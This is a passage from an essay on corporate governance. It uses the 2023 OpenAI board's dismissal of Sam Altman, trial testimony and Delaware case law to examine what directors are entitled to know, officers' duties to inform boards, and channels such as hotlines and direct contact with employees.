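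Another complaint concerns the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in other AI companies. Toner said in a 2024 podcast, not under oath, that Altman had never told the board he owned the fund, while presenting himself as an independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI. OpenAI said it had put the fund in Altman's name temporarily because that was the quickest way to start, and that he had no personal investment in it. By April 2024 he no longer owned it. According to Lopatto (2026), Altman testified that he had never received any money from the fund and had held the position because he was the only executive without OpenAI equity. His answer leaves open whether he told the directors.

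Toner also said in the podcast that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, so the directors could not tell how well those processes worked. She gave no details, but Murati described one incident under oath. She said that when OpenAI was preparing to release a model, reportedly GPT-4 Turbo, Altman told her the legal department had said it did not need review by the company's internal safety board. Asked whether that was true, she answered "no", according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. She had compared Altman's account with that of Jason Kwon, the head of the legal department, and the two did not match, according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*.

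Altman allegedly said this to Murati, not to the directors, who learned of it from others. David Schizer, an expert on nonprofits whom Musk's lawyers hired at $1,500 an hour, testified that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Schizer assumed the story was true and had no evidence of his own about it.

The last complaint concerns Toner herself. In October 2023 she published a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. She says Altman then lied to other directors to get her off the board. Sutskever confirmed in sworn pretrial testimony that he had discussed her removal with Altman and had at one point supported it, because he thought publishing the paper was close to plainly inappropriate for a director. Wanting her to leave was therefore not suspicious in itself. But the directors could investigate the alleged lies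 themselves by comparing what Altman had told each of them.

According to Toner, the directors let each incident pass for years. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) quotes her as saying that Altman always had an "innocuous-sounding explanation". McCauley testified that the directors came to have "real doubts" about whether they could trust what he told them, according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site. They acted on the pattern rather than any single incident, which is a reasonable way to judge someone over several years but hard to explain quickly to people who were not there.

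### Murati's screenshots and Sutskever's memo

The outside directors learned of much of the pattern from executives who worked under Altman. Murati had first complained to Altman himself. In September 2022 she wrote a list of criticisms, apparently shared with him, in which she said that constant panic and changing priorities were creating chaos. Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, adds that she asked him to bring his concerns to her directly rather than let her hear them from others.

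Sutskever said in his October 2025 deposition that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He thought it was impossible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Several directors then left in quick succession. Toner recalls that the process began when Sutskever came to her with serious concerns. He had not had much contact with her or McCauley that year.

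After some discussion, the outside directors asked Sutskever for supporting screenshots. He thought the request had probably come from D'Angelo. He wrote a 52-page memo, and on its first page he accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. Most, and possibly all, of the screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever sent the memo only to the three outside directors, in a disappearing email, because he was afraid of leaks. He kept it from Altman because he thought if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear." He also wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

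OpenAI's lawyer went through the memo with Sutskever and asked where the claims had come from.

| Claim in the memo | How it reached Sutskever | What he did to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Altman misled Murati about whether the lawyers wanted a safety review | From Murati, with screenshots | Did not ask Kwon, and did not know whether the model had gone through the review |
| Altman had lost an earlier job, running the startup incubator Y Combinator, over similar behaviour | From Murati, who had apparently heard it from Brad Lightcap, another executive | Did not ask Lightcap |
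| Altman subtly retaliated against Murati for her criticism | From Murati, with a screenshot of her review of him | Did not ask Diane Yoon, who had sat in on their meetings |
| Brockman had left an earlier employer on bad terms | From Murati | Did not ask Brockman |
| Altman told Sutskever and another researcher conflicting things about how the company would be run | Partly from his own conversations with Altman | He already knew what Altman had told him |

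Sutskever said he had fully believed Murati and that it had not occurred to him to speak to the people named in the memo. He realised in hindsight that he had only thought he knew what had happened with the safety review. He had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", and now treated secondhand knowledge as a reason to investigate further. However, he did not withdraw the claim, and when the lawyer asked whether he had learned any facts that changed his view, he said no.

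Some of the evidence was better than hearsay because it came in screenshots, which show what people wrote at the time. But Murati chose which messages to pass on, and a message in which Altman tells her what Kwon said doesn't prove that Kwon said it. Murati later testified that she had compared Altman's account with Kwon's, so the claim about that conversation may have been sounder than Sutskever could have known from his own inquiries.

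The memo suggested that the directors talk to several people, including Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder. Sutskever did not know whether they had, and was not aware of any director speaking to Peter Welinder, whom the memo named as a witness. The directors did talk to Murati. Toner testified that these conversations were a significant factor in the decision, and that Murati's and Sutskever's concerns had materially advanced the board's own. But Sutskever was often repeating Murati's account, so their agreement was weaker evidence than the same complaint made independently by two senior executives.

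The people who had this information disagreed about what it meant. Some directors saw the documents as proof that Altman could not be trusted with a technology on which humanity's future might depend, according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). Murati testified that her concerns were "completely management related" and that she had wanted Altman to stay. McCauley's testimony helps explain the disagreement. She expected the stakes for AI safety to rise a lot, and OpenAI's structure depended on its leaders keeping the board informed. A director who thinks that way may dismiss a chief executive over falsehoods that a colleague would treat as bad management.

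Sutskever called the process "rushed", and blamed the board's inexperience.

### The staff had not seen the evidence

The directors announced Altman's dismissal on November 17, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board but giving no examples. Employees had not seen the memo. Sutskever had expected them not to feel strongly about the dismissal.

McCauley testified that the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman telephoning employees to say there had been an "evil coup". The two men knew whom to call, but the directors had no comparable way to reach the staff. Sutskever remembered seeing McCauley at the company's offices about as often as the board met, and she and Toner did not always attend those meetings in person.

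Murati could have explained the decision better than anyone, because she led much of the staff, had supplied much of the evidence, and had just been made interim chief executive by the board. Toner testified that Murati showed no interest in telling her team about her part in the decision, and wanted the board to make it look legitimate before she would support it. According to Toner, Murati didn't realize that her own position would influence the outcome.

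Murati remembered it differently. She pressed the directors for a fuller justification, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), and thought the company was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart." She also testified that the board had not followed a process people could trust. Yet Field quotes text messages from that weekend in which she told Altman that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons". Perhaps she found the reasons inadequate. Someone who reports a problem may want the board to fix it without dismissing anybody, so directors cannot assume that an informant will support how they act on the information.

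By Sunday night the directors had decided to replace Murati with Emmett Shear, an outsider who had run the video company Twitch. They also put out a second statement, which said Altman's lack of transparency had undermined their ability to supervise the company. Like the first, it gave no examples. More than 750 employees, nearly the whole staff, then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them all. Murati's name came first, and Sutskever signed too. He later testified that he did so to try to keep the company from being destroyed, according to *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026).

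The letter shows that the staff wanted Altman back, but little about whether he had misled the board, because few signers had any means of knowing. Many also owned OpenAI shares that could have lost much of their value if the company collapsed.

Toner first gave her side in public that December, when she told the Wall Street Journal that the directors had wanted to make OpenAI better able to achieve its mission, according to Fortune (2023). She described the ChatGPT launch and the startup fund the following May. The directors may have had good reasons to say little in November, since examples from the memo would probably have identified Murati as a source and a public accusation of lying could have led to a lawsuit. But employees had to decide that month whether to believe a chief executive they knew or a one-sentence accusation from people most of them had hardly met.

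### The WilmerHale review

A special committee of the new board, chaired by Taylor and Summers, hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. The firm interviewed dozens of people, including Toner and McCauley, and went through more than 30,000 documents, so it had far more information than the directors had in November.

According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale attributed the old board's dismissal of Altman to a loss of trust between him and the directors, not to concern about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors, customers or business partners. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. It also found that his conduct did not mandate his removal.

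The summary of WilmerHale's review does not contradict Toner's main complaint, that Altman had been dishonest with the board, because it did not rule out such dishonesty as a reason for dismissing him. Conduct can also justify a dismissal without requiring it. The summary is harder to reconcile with her complaint that the board received false information about safety processes, since that is also a safety problem. WilmerHale may have rejected that complaint, or thought it played a small part in the decision to dismiss Altman.

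Outsiders cannot tell which, because OpenAI released only the summary, and WilmerHale reportedly never produced a written report. The boards of Enron and Wells Fargo published long reports on their scandals, so readers could compare the evidence with the conclusions. Zilis testified that nothing about the episode concerned her more than the firm's failure to tell the public what had really happened. The lack of a report is also a problem for OpenAI's directors, because those who join later have to rely on what their colleagues remember of WilmerHale's findings. One of those colleagues, Summers, announced in November 2025 that he was leaving the board over an unrelated matter.

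Neither Taylor nor Summers had taken part in dismissing Altman. They point out that the old board, including Toner and McCauley, had asked them to serve. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt their independence, though he was too far removed from the investigation to judge its integrity. But Summers had joined the board as part of an effort to bring Altman back, according to Fortune (2025). If the review had found that Altman lied, he and Taylor would have had to consider dismissing him again, a few months after almost the entire staff had threatened to resign over his first dismissal. Nestlé's board faced a milder version of this problem when it investigated a chief executive it had recently appointed.

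### Altman's answer and the verdict

In their Economist article, Taylor and Summers rejected Toner and McCauley's account of events. They wrote that in six months of almost daily contact they had found Altman "highly forthcoming" and consistently collegial with his managers. Murati disagreed about how he treated his managers, testifying that after his return he still put off decisions and told people what they wanted to hear.

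Taylor and Summers knew first-hand what Altman told them, but they had not been on the board before the dismissal. A chief executive who has just been dismissed for a lack of candour and then reinstated has strong reason to be open with the next board, whether or not the accusation was fair.

According to KTVU's *Live updates*, Altman testified on May 12, 2026, that he "was not trying to deceive the Board" and attributed the dispute to misunderstandings, which he regretted. Under cross-examination he spoke of a breakdown of trust and "a big difference of opinion". Musk's lawyer asked whether people Altman had done business with had called him a liar. Altman said he had heard people say that, but told the court he was honest and trustworthy. He confirmed that he holds an indirect interest in OpenAI through Y Combinator, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI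 Chat With Musk* (2026).

OpenAI also called Jeremy Kolter, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University who joined its board in August 2024. Kolter said that in his experience the company had not put profit ahead of safety. He could not say what directors had heard in 2023.

On May 18, after deliberating for less than two hours, the jury of nine found that Musk had filed his claims too late. He had accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves unjustly, and Microsoft of helping them. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal.

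The verdict form published by The Decoder (2026) shows that the jurors answered only the questions about the time limit. The court therefore did not decide whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed the charity's mission, whether Altman had misled the directors, or whether they were right to dismiss him. It might not have decided the last two questions even if Musk had sued in time. His claims were about the charity and its money, and his lawyers used the directors' testimony mainly to attack Altman's credibility. A jury could have ruled for or against Musk without settling what Altman told the board about ChatGPT or the startup fund.

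### Checking a story without alerting the chief executive

OpenAI's outside directors had a large set of internal documents that the chief executive had not chosen, which few boards get. Their secrecy probably helped, because if Altman had known about the memo, he could have spoken to each director separately and offered an explanation for each incident, which Toner said had worked for years.

Secrecy also made the memo hard to check. Kwon, Yoon and Lightcap all worked under Altman, and any of them might have told him about a question the same day. Sutskever's explanation is that he did not think to check, but a more experienced director would have faced the same risk of alerting Altman.

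The directors could have checked some of the memo's claims without questioning anyone named in it. If OpenAI's safety board kept records, they would show whether it had reviewed GPT-4 Turbo. A director could have asked for all of that board's decisions from the past year, so that the request did not single out one model. Legal records would show who owned an investment fund. The directors could also have hired a law firm to copy the relevant emails first, interview the people named in the memo on a single day, and then send Altman written questions. If his answers contradicted the emails, the directors would have had evidence that did not depend on Murati. If his answers held up, the directors would have learned that some of the memo was wrong while they could still change their minds.

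This would have taken weeks, Altman might have found out halfway through, and it might not have changed how the staff reacted. But the directors needed the staff to accept their decision, and they could show employees only a conclusion. Before acting, they could at least have asked Murati whether she would repeat her account to her own team. If she had refused, they would have known they needed evidence they could show employees without relying on her.

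## What are directors entitled to know, and what must officers tell them?

OpenAI's outside directors got much of their evidence about Sam Altman from a colleague's screenshots, although the law gave them a way to demand documents from the company. OpenAI's nonprofit and many large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware law governs what their directors and officers owe the company. That law lets a director examine almost any company record, but it also protects directors who never ask to see one.

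### The right to look

Section 220(d) of Delaware's corporation statute, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, lets any director examine the company's books and "other corporate records" for a purpose reasonably related to being a director. If the company refuses, the director can go to the Court of Chancery, which hears Delaware's corporate disputes. The company must then prove that the director's purpose is improper. JD Supra notes that directors of nonstock corporations, the form most Delaware nonprofits take, have the same right.

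A dispute at Morgans Hotel Group shows how far the right goes. In March 2013 Jason Kalisman, a director whose investment firm was the company's largest shareholder, asked whether any deal was under consideration, and the company's lawyer told him there was none. Days later, on a Friday, he got notice that the board would meet the next afternoon to approve a deal giving a Miami Beach hotel and a subsidiary to investors controlled by another director. Kalisman received 462 pages of documents that day, which would take more than 15 hours to read at 30 pages an hour. He objected, but all the other directors voted for the deal.

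Kalisman sued, and the company tried to withhold its lawyers' advice from him as privileged. Eighteen days after the vote, the judge, Laster (2013), ruled in *Kalisman, et al. v. Friedman, et al* that the company could not withhold the advice the board had received before voting. He called a director's right to information "essentially unfettered" and said a company cannot choose which directors receive what. Nor can a company refuse information because it fears a director will misuse it, since it can sue if that happens.

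Laster listed three limits on a director's access to legal advice. Directors can agree to restrictions in advance. The board can openly form a committee that excludes a director. It can also withhold advice from a director who has clearly become an opponent of the company.

These rules can hinder an investigation into the chief executive, who usually sits on the board and has the same rights as other directors. If the outside directors ask the company's lawyers whether the chief executive has lied, the chief executive may be entitled to read the answer. A committee with its own lawyers can keep their advice private, but openly forming one alerts the chief executive.

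Directors seldom go to court over records. Morris James' *Court Of Chancery Explains Director Right To Information* attributes this to how broad their right to information is, which presumably persuades most companies to hand over the records. Directors may also be reluctant to sue a company while they still serve on its board. The law firm advises them to ask for what they need instead of "all communications", but this favors directors who already know what exists. A director who has never heard of a safety test cannot ask for its log, and section 220(d) does not oblige the company to run a test. It would help if directors could first see a complete list of the tests the company has run and choose from it.

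### Why few directors look

Under section 141(e) of the same statute (the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*), directors are "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on company records and on reports from officers, employees and board committees. The protection also covers reliance on outside experts whom the company chose with reasonable care. H2O's *DGCL § 141(e) Reliance*, a legal casebook, explains that directors can't be expected to verify every detail. Few people would join a board if they had to pay for every false statement in a 300-page pack.

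The law's protection for directors who rely on officers has limits. In 1980 the directors of Trans Union, a railcar-leasing company, approved its sale at a two-hour meeting, relying largely on a 20-minute talk by the chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom. The Delaware Supreme Court held in *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985) that section 141(e) did not protect them, because Van Gorkom knew little about what the company was worth and the directors had not asked. Delaware changed its law the next year to let companies excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, and most large companies did so.

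A director who accepts a reassuring report therefore runs little legal risk. One who inspects the underlying records and finds something alarming can no longer rely on the report in good faith, and must persuade the board to act or explain later why nothing happened, so a director who thinks mainly about liability may prefer not to look. The law does not protect a director who suspects that a report is false, but that suspicion is difficult to prove. If a dangerous chief executive deceives the board completely, section 141(e) protects every director.

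### The duty to have a reporting system

Directors cannot rely on reports about a subject if they never arranged to receive any. *Caremark* (1996) involved a health-care company that had paid about $250 million over alleged kickbacks to doctors. The Court of Chancery said directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings them information about legal compliance. They breach this duty if they never try to set one up, or if they have one and knowingly ignore the information it provides. The court warned that claims for breach of this duty would be among the hardest in corporate law to win, and for two decades shareholders rarely got one past a motion to dismiss.

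*Marchand v. Barnhill*, a case about Blue Bell Creameries, changed that. The company made only ice cream. In 2015, listeria in its products killed three people, and it had to recall everything it sold. According to VanHofwegen's case summary, managers had received ten reports of listeria in the previous year, none of which appeared in the board's minutes. Mondaq adds that the company's food-safety problems had allegedly been getting worse. The board had heard some favorable news about food safety, but not the reports that contradicted it.

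In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, the directors argued that the company followed federal food-safety rules and that managers regularly discussed operations with them. Strine (2019), writing for a unanimous Delaware Supreme Court, let the shareholder's claim proceed. As JD Supra explains, the board had no food-safety committee, no process that required managers to report on food safety and no schedule for discussing it. Complying with the regulator's rules did not show that the board itself was monitoring anything. Managers at any company would mention some operational matter at every board meeting, so if that were enough, the duty to monitor would require nothing of directors.

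Boeing's directors faced a similar claim after two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Software that could push the nose down relied on a single sensor. Boeing knew from its own testing that the result could be catastrophic if the software activated and a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond. A factory manager had also urged the head of the 737 program to halt production over quality problems. None of this reached the board before the first crash. Afterwards the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, assured the directors that the aircraft was safe, and in February 2019 they put off an internal investigation.

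The Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021) let the claim against the directors proceed on both grounds. The shareholders alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and didn't discuss it regularly, and that managers decided for themselves what to report. They also alleged that the directors treated the first crash mainly as a public relations and legal problem instead of a warning about the aircraft. The court decided only whether these allegations were strong enough for the case to continue. Boeing's directors settled for $237.5 million, as JD Supra reports, and their insurers paid.

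A safety committee and a quarterly report would have put both boards in a stronger legal position and given directors a regular occasion to ask about listeria or sensors. But the duty is to make a good-faith effort, and courts do not require the system to work well. In the ruling quoted in Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors' Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019), the court faulted a board that had "undertaken no efforts" to inform itself. A quarterly report can therefore satisfy the requirement even if the chief executive controls its contents and uses that control to hide the danger.

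### What officers have to volunteer

Officers also have duties to the company. Stevelman and Haan write that officers' duty of candor applies to what they report to their superiors and the board as well as to public statements. Some statutes explicitly require this internal reporting. The D.C. Code's *§ 29–306.42. Standards of conduct for officers*, for example, requires officers to pass on material information to the superior or board to which they report. Delaware's statute has no equivalent, so its courts have had to develop the duty through case law.

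The main case arose from McDonald's under Steve Easterbrook. Shareholders alleged that the head of human resources, David Fairhurst, had ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment and had harassed employees himself. Laster, the judge in Kalisman's case, held in January 2023 that officers have a duty of oversight like the directors' duty in *Caremark*, though usually limited to their own area. They must make a good-faith effort to gather information and report serious warning signs upward. The chief executive's area is the whole company, and any officer may have to report a sufficiently serious warning sign outside their own area.

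But reporting upward does not always mean reporting to the board. Fairhurst's superior was Easterbrook, and a warning about a chief executive may never reach the board if it goes only to him. The duty is also hard to enforce, because the claim belongs to the company and the board normally decides whether to bring it. In March 2023 Laster dismissed the claims against the McDonald's directors, who had responded once they knew of the problem. The shareholders' claim against Fairhurst then failed as well, because the board could decide for itself whether to sue him.

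Courts treat deliberate deception more severely. In 1988 the publisher Macmillan was for sale, and its chief executive, Edward Evans, favored a bid by the investment firm Kohlberg Kravis Roberts, which had offered managers a stake in the business. Evans secretly told the firm what its rival, Robert Maxwell, had bid. He then said nothing while an adviser assured the board that the auction had been fair. In *Mills v. Macmillan* (1989) the Delaware Supreme Court called this a fraud on the board and blocked an agreement that would have let the firm buy some of Macmillan's most valuable businesses. The directors' approval did not protect the agreement, because Evans had deceived them to get it.

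An officer can breach the duty to inform the board by hiding a personal interest. While negotiating a merger in 2015, John Haley, the chief executive of the consulting firm Towers Watson, discussed a much larger pay package for himself at the combined company without telling the board. The Delaware Supreme Court revived a lawsuit against him in 2020, saying that information is material to a board if it is relevant and important enough to matter to directors making the decision. By that standard, an AI company's chief executive who asked the board to approve a model's release would have to disclose a secret plan to use the model personally.

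Companies can't promise in advance to excuse such conduct. According to the law firm Mintz, a Delaware charter can protect officers from damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. Courts can also undo a deal. These remedies should deter a chief executive who wants money, but one who expects to gain lasting control over a powerful technology may not care about a judgment several years later.

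### Channels the rules create

Publicly traded US companies must give outside directors some contact with people other than the chief executive. The New York Stock Exchange requires directors who are not managers to hold regular executive sessions, without management present. Companies listed on that exchange must also have an internal audit unit, which they may outsource, and the board's audit committee must periodically meet the auditors without management. Nasdaq also requires executive sessions, but not an internal audit unit.

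The rules set no minimum length or agenda for executive sessions, so a company can comply by holding a 15-minute session at the end of the day. Internal auditors can bring the board evidence it did not know to ask for, so they may be more useful than a right of inspection. But the exchange does not require the audit committee to set the head auditor's pay or approve their dismissal. If the chief executive decides both, the auditor has the conflict of interest that Tirole described.

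After Enron, Congress also made company lawyers a possible source of information for boards. Section 307 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required the SEC to write rules for lawyers who represent public companies before it. Under those rules, a lawyer who finds credible evidence of a serious violation of securities law, or of a breach of fiduciary duty, must report it to the chief legal officer, or to that officer and the chief executive. If they do not respond appropriately, the lawyer must report the evidence to the audit committee, another committee of outside directors or the full board. The lawyer can skip the first step if it would be futile.

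This rule might have helped at Enron, where outside lawyers reported their reassuring conclusions to management. But the duty applies only once a lawyer recognises a violation, and the chief executive can keep suspicious work away from the legal department. The chief legal officer can also end the matter with an answer that the lawyer reasonably finds satisfactory. Only the SEC can enforce the rule, and it has rarely, if ever, disciplined a lawyer for failing to report.

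### The chief executive who would not provide a budget

A Delaware ruling from April 2026 shows what directors can do when a chief executive openly refuses to inform them. Arthur T. Demoulas ran Market Basket, a New England grocery chain with 90 stores and almost $8 billion in annual revenue. Laster (2026), in *DSM HoldCo, Inc. v. Demoulas*, describes him as an excellent operator who believed that the company had "only one boss". An earlier board dismissed him in 2014, partly for withholding information. Employees walked out, customers stayed away and the company nearly went bankrupt before he returned as part of a family buyout.

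Between 2019 and 2023, Demoulas's three sisters, who together held a majority of the votes, put three outside directors on the five-member board. Demoulas was the only manager who attended board meetings, and he refused to bring others. The board received annual budgets from 2019 to 2021, but only because the company's lenders required them, and Demoulas stopped providing them once the company had repaid the loan. His personal lawyer was the company secretary, and she testified that she generally wrote the minutes to protect management.

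In August 2024 the three directors called an executive session and replaced the secretary with their own lawyer for that session. They gave Demoulas a list of requests, including quarterly budgets, a vote on large investments and presentations by the heads of the main departments. One of the other directors had already warned him about the list. Little changed in the following months. In spring 2025, after hearing rumors of another walkout, the three directors formed a committee without Demoulas's remaining ally on the board, suspended Demoulas and ordered an investigation. They later dismissed him.

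Laster upheld both decisions, although the company was doing well and the directors had acted on hearsay. They did not have to prove that a walkout was coming, because "the rules of evidence do not apply in business settings." A board can therefore dismiss a chief executive for obstructing its oversight without first winning a lawsuit over the information. The directors had also prepared better than OpenAI's. They had the backing of the majority owners, had sounded out a possible interim chief executive and had asked a retired executive whether employees would walk out again.

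Demoulas refused openly, but a chief executive who wanted to hide something would supply the budgets and bring well-rehearsed managers to every meeting. Directors would also be much weaker at a company whose founder controls the shareholder vote, because the founder could remove them.

### What shareholders and the public can enforce

In March 2025 Delaware sharply restricted what shareholders can inspect. Section 220, as published on Counsel Stack, now limits them mostly to formal documents such as board minutes, the papers behind board decisions and directors' independence questionnaires. To get other records, such as managers' emails, a shareholder must generally show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that those specific records are essential. The change left directors' broader inspection rights in place.

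Shareholders can still use minutes to show that a board never discussed safety. But since the 2025 change, they have more difficulty finding out, before suing, what managers knew and kept from the board, which was half of the case against Blue Bell's directors. After the Boeing ruling, Weil Gotshal (2021) advised boards to document their safety oversight in records that shareholders could obtain. Those records are now more important, and a company secretary who is loyal to the chief executive has more influence over what a court will see.

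Nonprofits have no shareholders to bring such suits. The state attorney general is usually the main outside enforcer, and can negotiate as well as sue, as California's did with OpenAI in 2025. OpenAI's for-profit company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies with a stated public purpose. Their directors must balance that purpose, shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people the company affects. They could therefore more easily argue that asking about safety is part of the job even when it is unprofitable, which strengthens a request for records under section 220(d).

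Members of the public who would be harmed by a dangerous model still have no right to sue over that balance. Delaware allows such suits only by shareholders who own at least 2% of the company. If the company is listed, shares worth $2 million are enough when that is less than 2%. Few small investors in a private AI company would qualify, and the largest investors may include the chief executive. Directors don't need a minimum shareholding to use their right of inspection, and a single director can use it before anything has gone wrong.

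## Should directors talk to employees without going through the chief executive?

Directors can inspect almost any company record, but they have to know it exists, and often only employees can tell them. In Dyck, Morse and Zingales's study of corporate fraud, employees exposed more cases than auditors or the press did. Yet directors mostly meet employees in presentations that the chief executive has approved, and many chief executives want to keep it that way. In a 2001 survey of 132 chief executives, cited by Sharpe, almost half of the North Americans did not agree that directors should have access to employees and facilities outside the boardroom, and another quarter were unsure.

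Directors should be able to talk to employees without going through the chief executive, but they should do so routinely and under rules that the chief executive knows. A board that talks to staff only when it suspects something exposes the employees it talks to and can damage the authority of an honest chief executive.

### Six ways to reach employees

| Channel | Who starts the contact | Who learns of it | How a chief executive could block it |
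|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled private meetings with senior staff | The board, on a fixed calendar | The chief executive knows the date, but not what the employee said unless someone reveals it | Fill the senior posts with loyal people, or question them afterwards |
| Site visits | Directors | Local managers, usually in advance | Choose the site, the guide and the people directors meet |
| Ombudsperson who reports to the board | An employee or the ombudsperson | The ombudsperson, then the board | Control the ombudsperson's budget, pay or access to records |
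| Hotline to a board committee | An employee, often anonymously | Whoever sorts the reports, then the committee | Have subordinates sort the reports |
| Employee directors | Colleagues who approach them, or the directors themselves | Other directors, who may include the chief executive | Influence their election or their later career |
| German right to question heads of department | An audit committee member, through the committee's chair | The whole committee and the management board | Put pressure on the head of department after being notified |

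A board needs at least one channel for directors to approach employees and another for employees to approach directors. Employees may not be brave enough to speak up unprompted, but directors who start the contact learn only what they think to ask about.

Site visits and private meetings are inexpensive, and directors seem to learn a lot from informal contact. In a book that Sharpe cites, directors said they learned more about the business from casual conversation with managers, often over meals or while travelling, than from board meetings. Sharpe also proposes an ombudsperson, an insider who hears employees' concerns and reports directly to the board. Many companies already have a similar post, but its holder often reports to the chief executive. Employees may also suspect an ombudsperson of spying for management, whereas a visiting director is obviously an outsider.

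Employee directors are common in Germany, where workers elect a third of the supervisory board at companies with more than 500 employees and half at those with more than 2,000. They know the company from the inside, but their presence on the board does not always prevent deception. Employee representatives held 10 of the 20 seats on Volkswagen's supervisory board when US regulators exposed the company's cheating on diesel emissions in 2015.

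In 2021, in response to Wirecard, Germany gave every member of a listed company's audit committee the right to request information directly from the heads of the central departments that deal with the committee's subjects, such as accounting and risk control. The request goes through the committee's chair, who must share the answer with every member. The company must also tell the management board about the request without delay. With this right, a committee member at Wirecard could have asked the head of accounting for proof of the €1.9 billion, but Markus Braun would have found out about the question almost at once.

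### What comes through a hotline

Section 301 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the audit committees of listed US companies to set up a procedure for complaints about accounting and auditing that employees can use confidentially and anonymously. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million reports that employees and others had made to more than 1,000 listed US companies. About 55% concerned personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination, and 16% concerned business integrity, which includes bribery and falsified records. Only 0.7%, or roughly 14 reports per company over the whole period, were about accounting, the subject for which Congress required the procedure.

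A warning about the chief executive could easily get lost among the many complaints about other things. Someone has to read each hotline report and decide which ones the board should see. If that person works for the chief executive, the hotline is no more independent of the chief executive than the board pack is.

Stubben and Welch also found that companies with more reports went on to have fewer and smaller government fines and material lawsuits. They summarise an earlier version of the study in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018). In that version, companies with hotline use one standard deviation higher had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4% less in settlements. Well-run companies may simply be better both at encouraging reports and at staying out of court. Still, the finding suggests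 that directors should not treat heavy hotline use as a sign that a company is in trouble.

A quiet hotline may be more worrying than a busy one. According to the same summary, companies that gave managers more protection from shareholders made less use of their hotlines, as did companies whose accounts showed more signs of earnings manipulation. Active hotlines may have prevented some of that manipulation, but a board with a powerful chief executive still has little reason to be reassured by a lack of complaints.

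Some hotlines don't work at all. For *Paper Versus Practice*, Soltes (2020) sent nearly 250 large US companies four invented inquiries each, about manipulated accounts, bribery, harassment and discrimination. A fifth of the companies had at least one obstacle to reporting, such as a disconnected phone line, an email address that bounced or a link to the wrong website. About 10% did not respond in time. Soltes had also planned to make reports by phone but dropped this during the pilot, partly because call-takers wrote down such different versions. One company's line cut off twice, after 11 and 13 minutes.

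About 13% of the companies sampled in Soltes's 2018 draft, *The Difficulty of Being Good*, explicitly discouraged anonymous reports. These companies were more likely to have recent regulatory violations and signs of weak internal controls. The sample left out smaller companies, whose hotlines are probably worse.

The response rate of about 90% still counts against the view that companies set up hotlines only to protect themselves in court. But Soltes measured only whether a company answered, not whether it investigated properly. A manager at the security company ADT, quoted in the draft, wrote that its hotline received more than 100 fraud allegations a year and that nobody had adequately investigated them before 2014. The hotline received more than seven calls over two years that could have led the company to one theft scheme much earlier.

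Directors can repeat part of Soltes's test themselves. A committee chair could submit a harmless test report about the chief executive through the hotline, with a code word that only the committee knows, then check how long the report takes to reach the committee and who opened it along the way.

### Executives who were there first

Private meetings with senior staff are useful only if the staff are willing to disagree with the chief executive. *Bottom-up Corporate Governance* (Landier, Sauvagnat and colleagues, 2013) counted top executives as independent of the chief executive if they had joined the company before the chief executive. Companies with a smaller share of such executives were less profitable and did worse for shareholders after large acquisitions. These results held after adjusting for the board's independence.

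strategy+business' *The Power of “Independent” Senior Executives* gives the numbers. The study covered about 1,850 large US companies a year between 1992 and 2009. Having fewer independent executives went with a return on assets 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points lower, though the summary does not make clear how many fewer. Four years after an acquisition worth more than $300 million, companies with fewer independent executives had lost about 45%, against 16% for companies with more of them.

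Landier and colleagues think these executives restrain the chief executive, whom they see almost every day. The study does not show that they tell the board anything, but it suggests that directors should talk to them first, and it gives the board a reason to notice when the last of them leaves. At an AI company still run by its founder, hardly anyone will have joined before the chief executive. As a substitute, the board could reserve the final decision on hiring and dismissing a few people, such as the heads of safety, security and finance.

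### The case for a chain of command

Many companies discourage employees from bypassing their boss. Friebel and Raith (2004), in *Abuse of Authority and Hierarchical Communication*, argue that this can keep managers from hiring weak staff. In their model, a manager hires a worker, and top management may later give the worker the manager's job if it learns that the worker is better.

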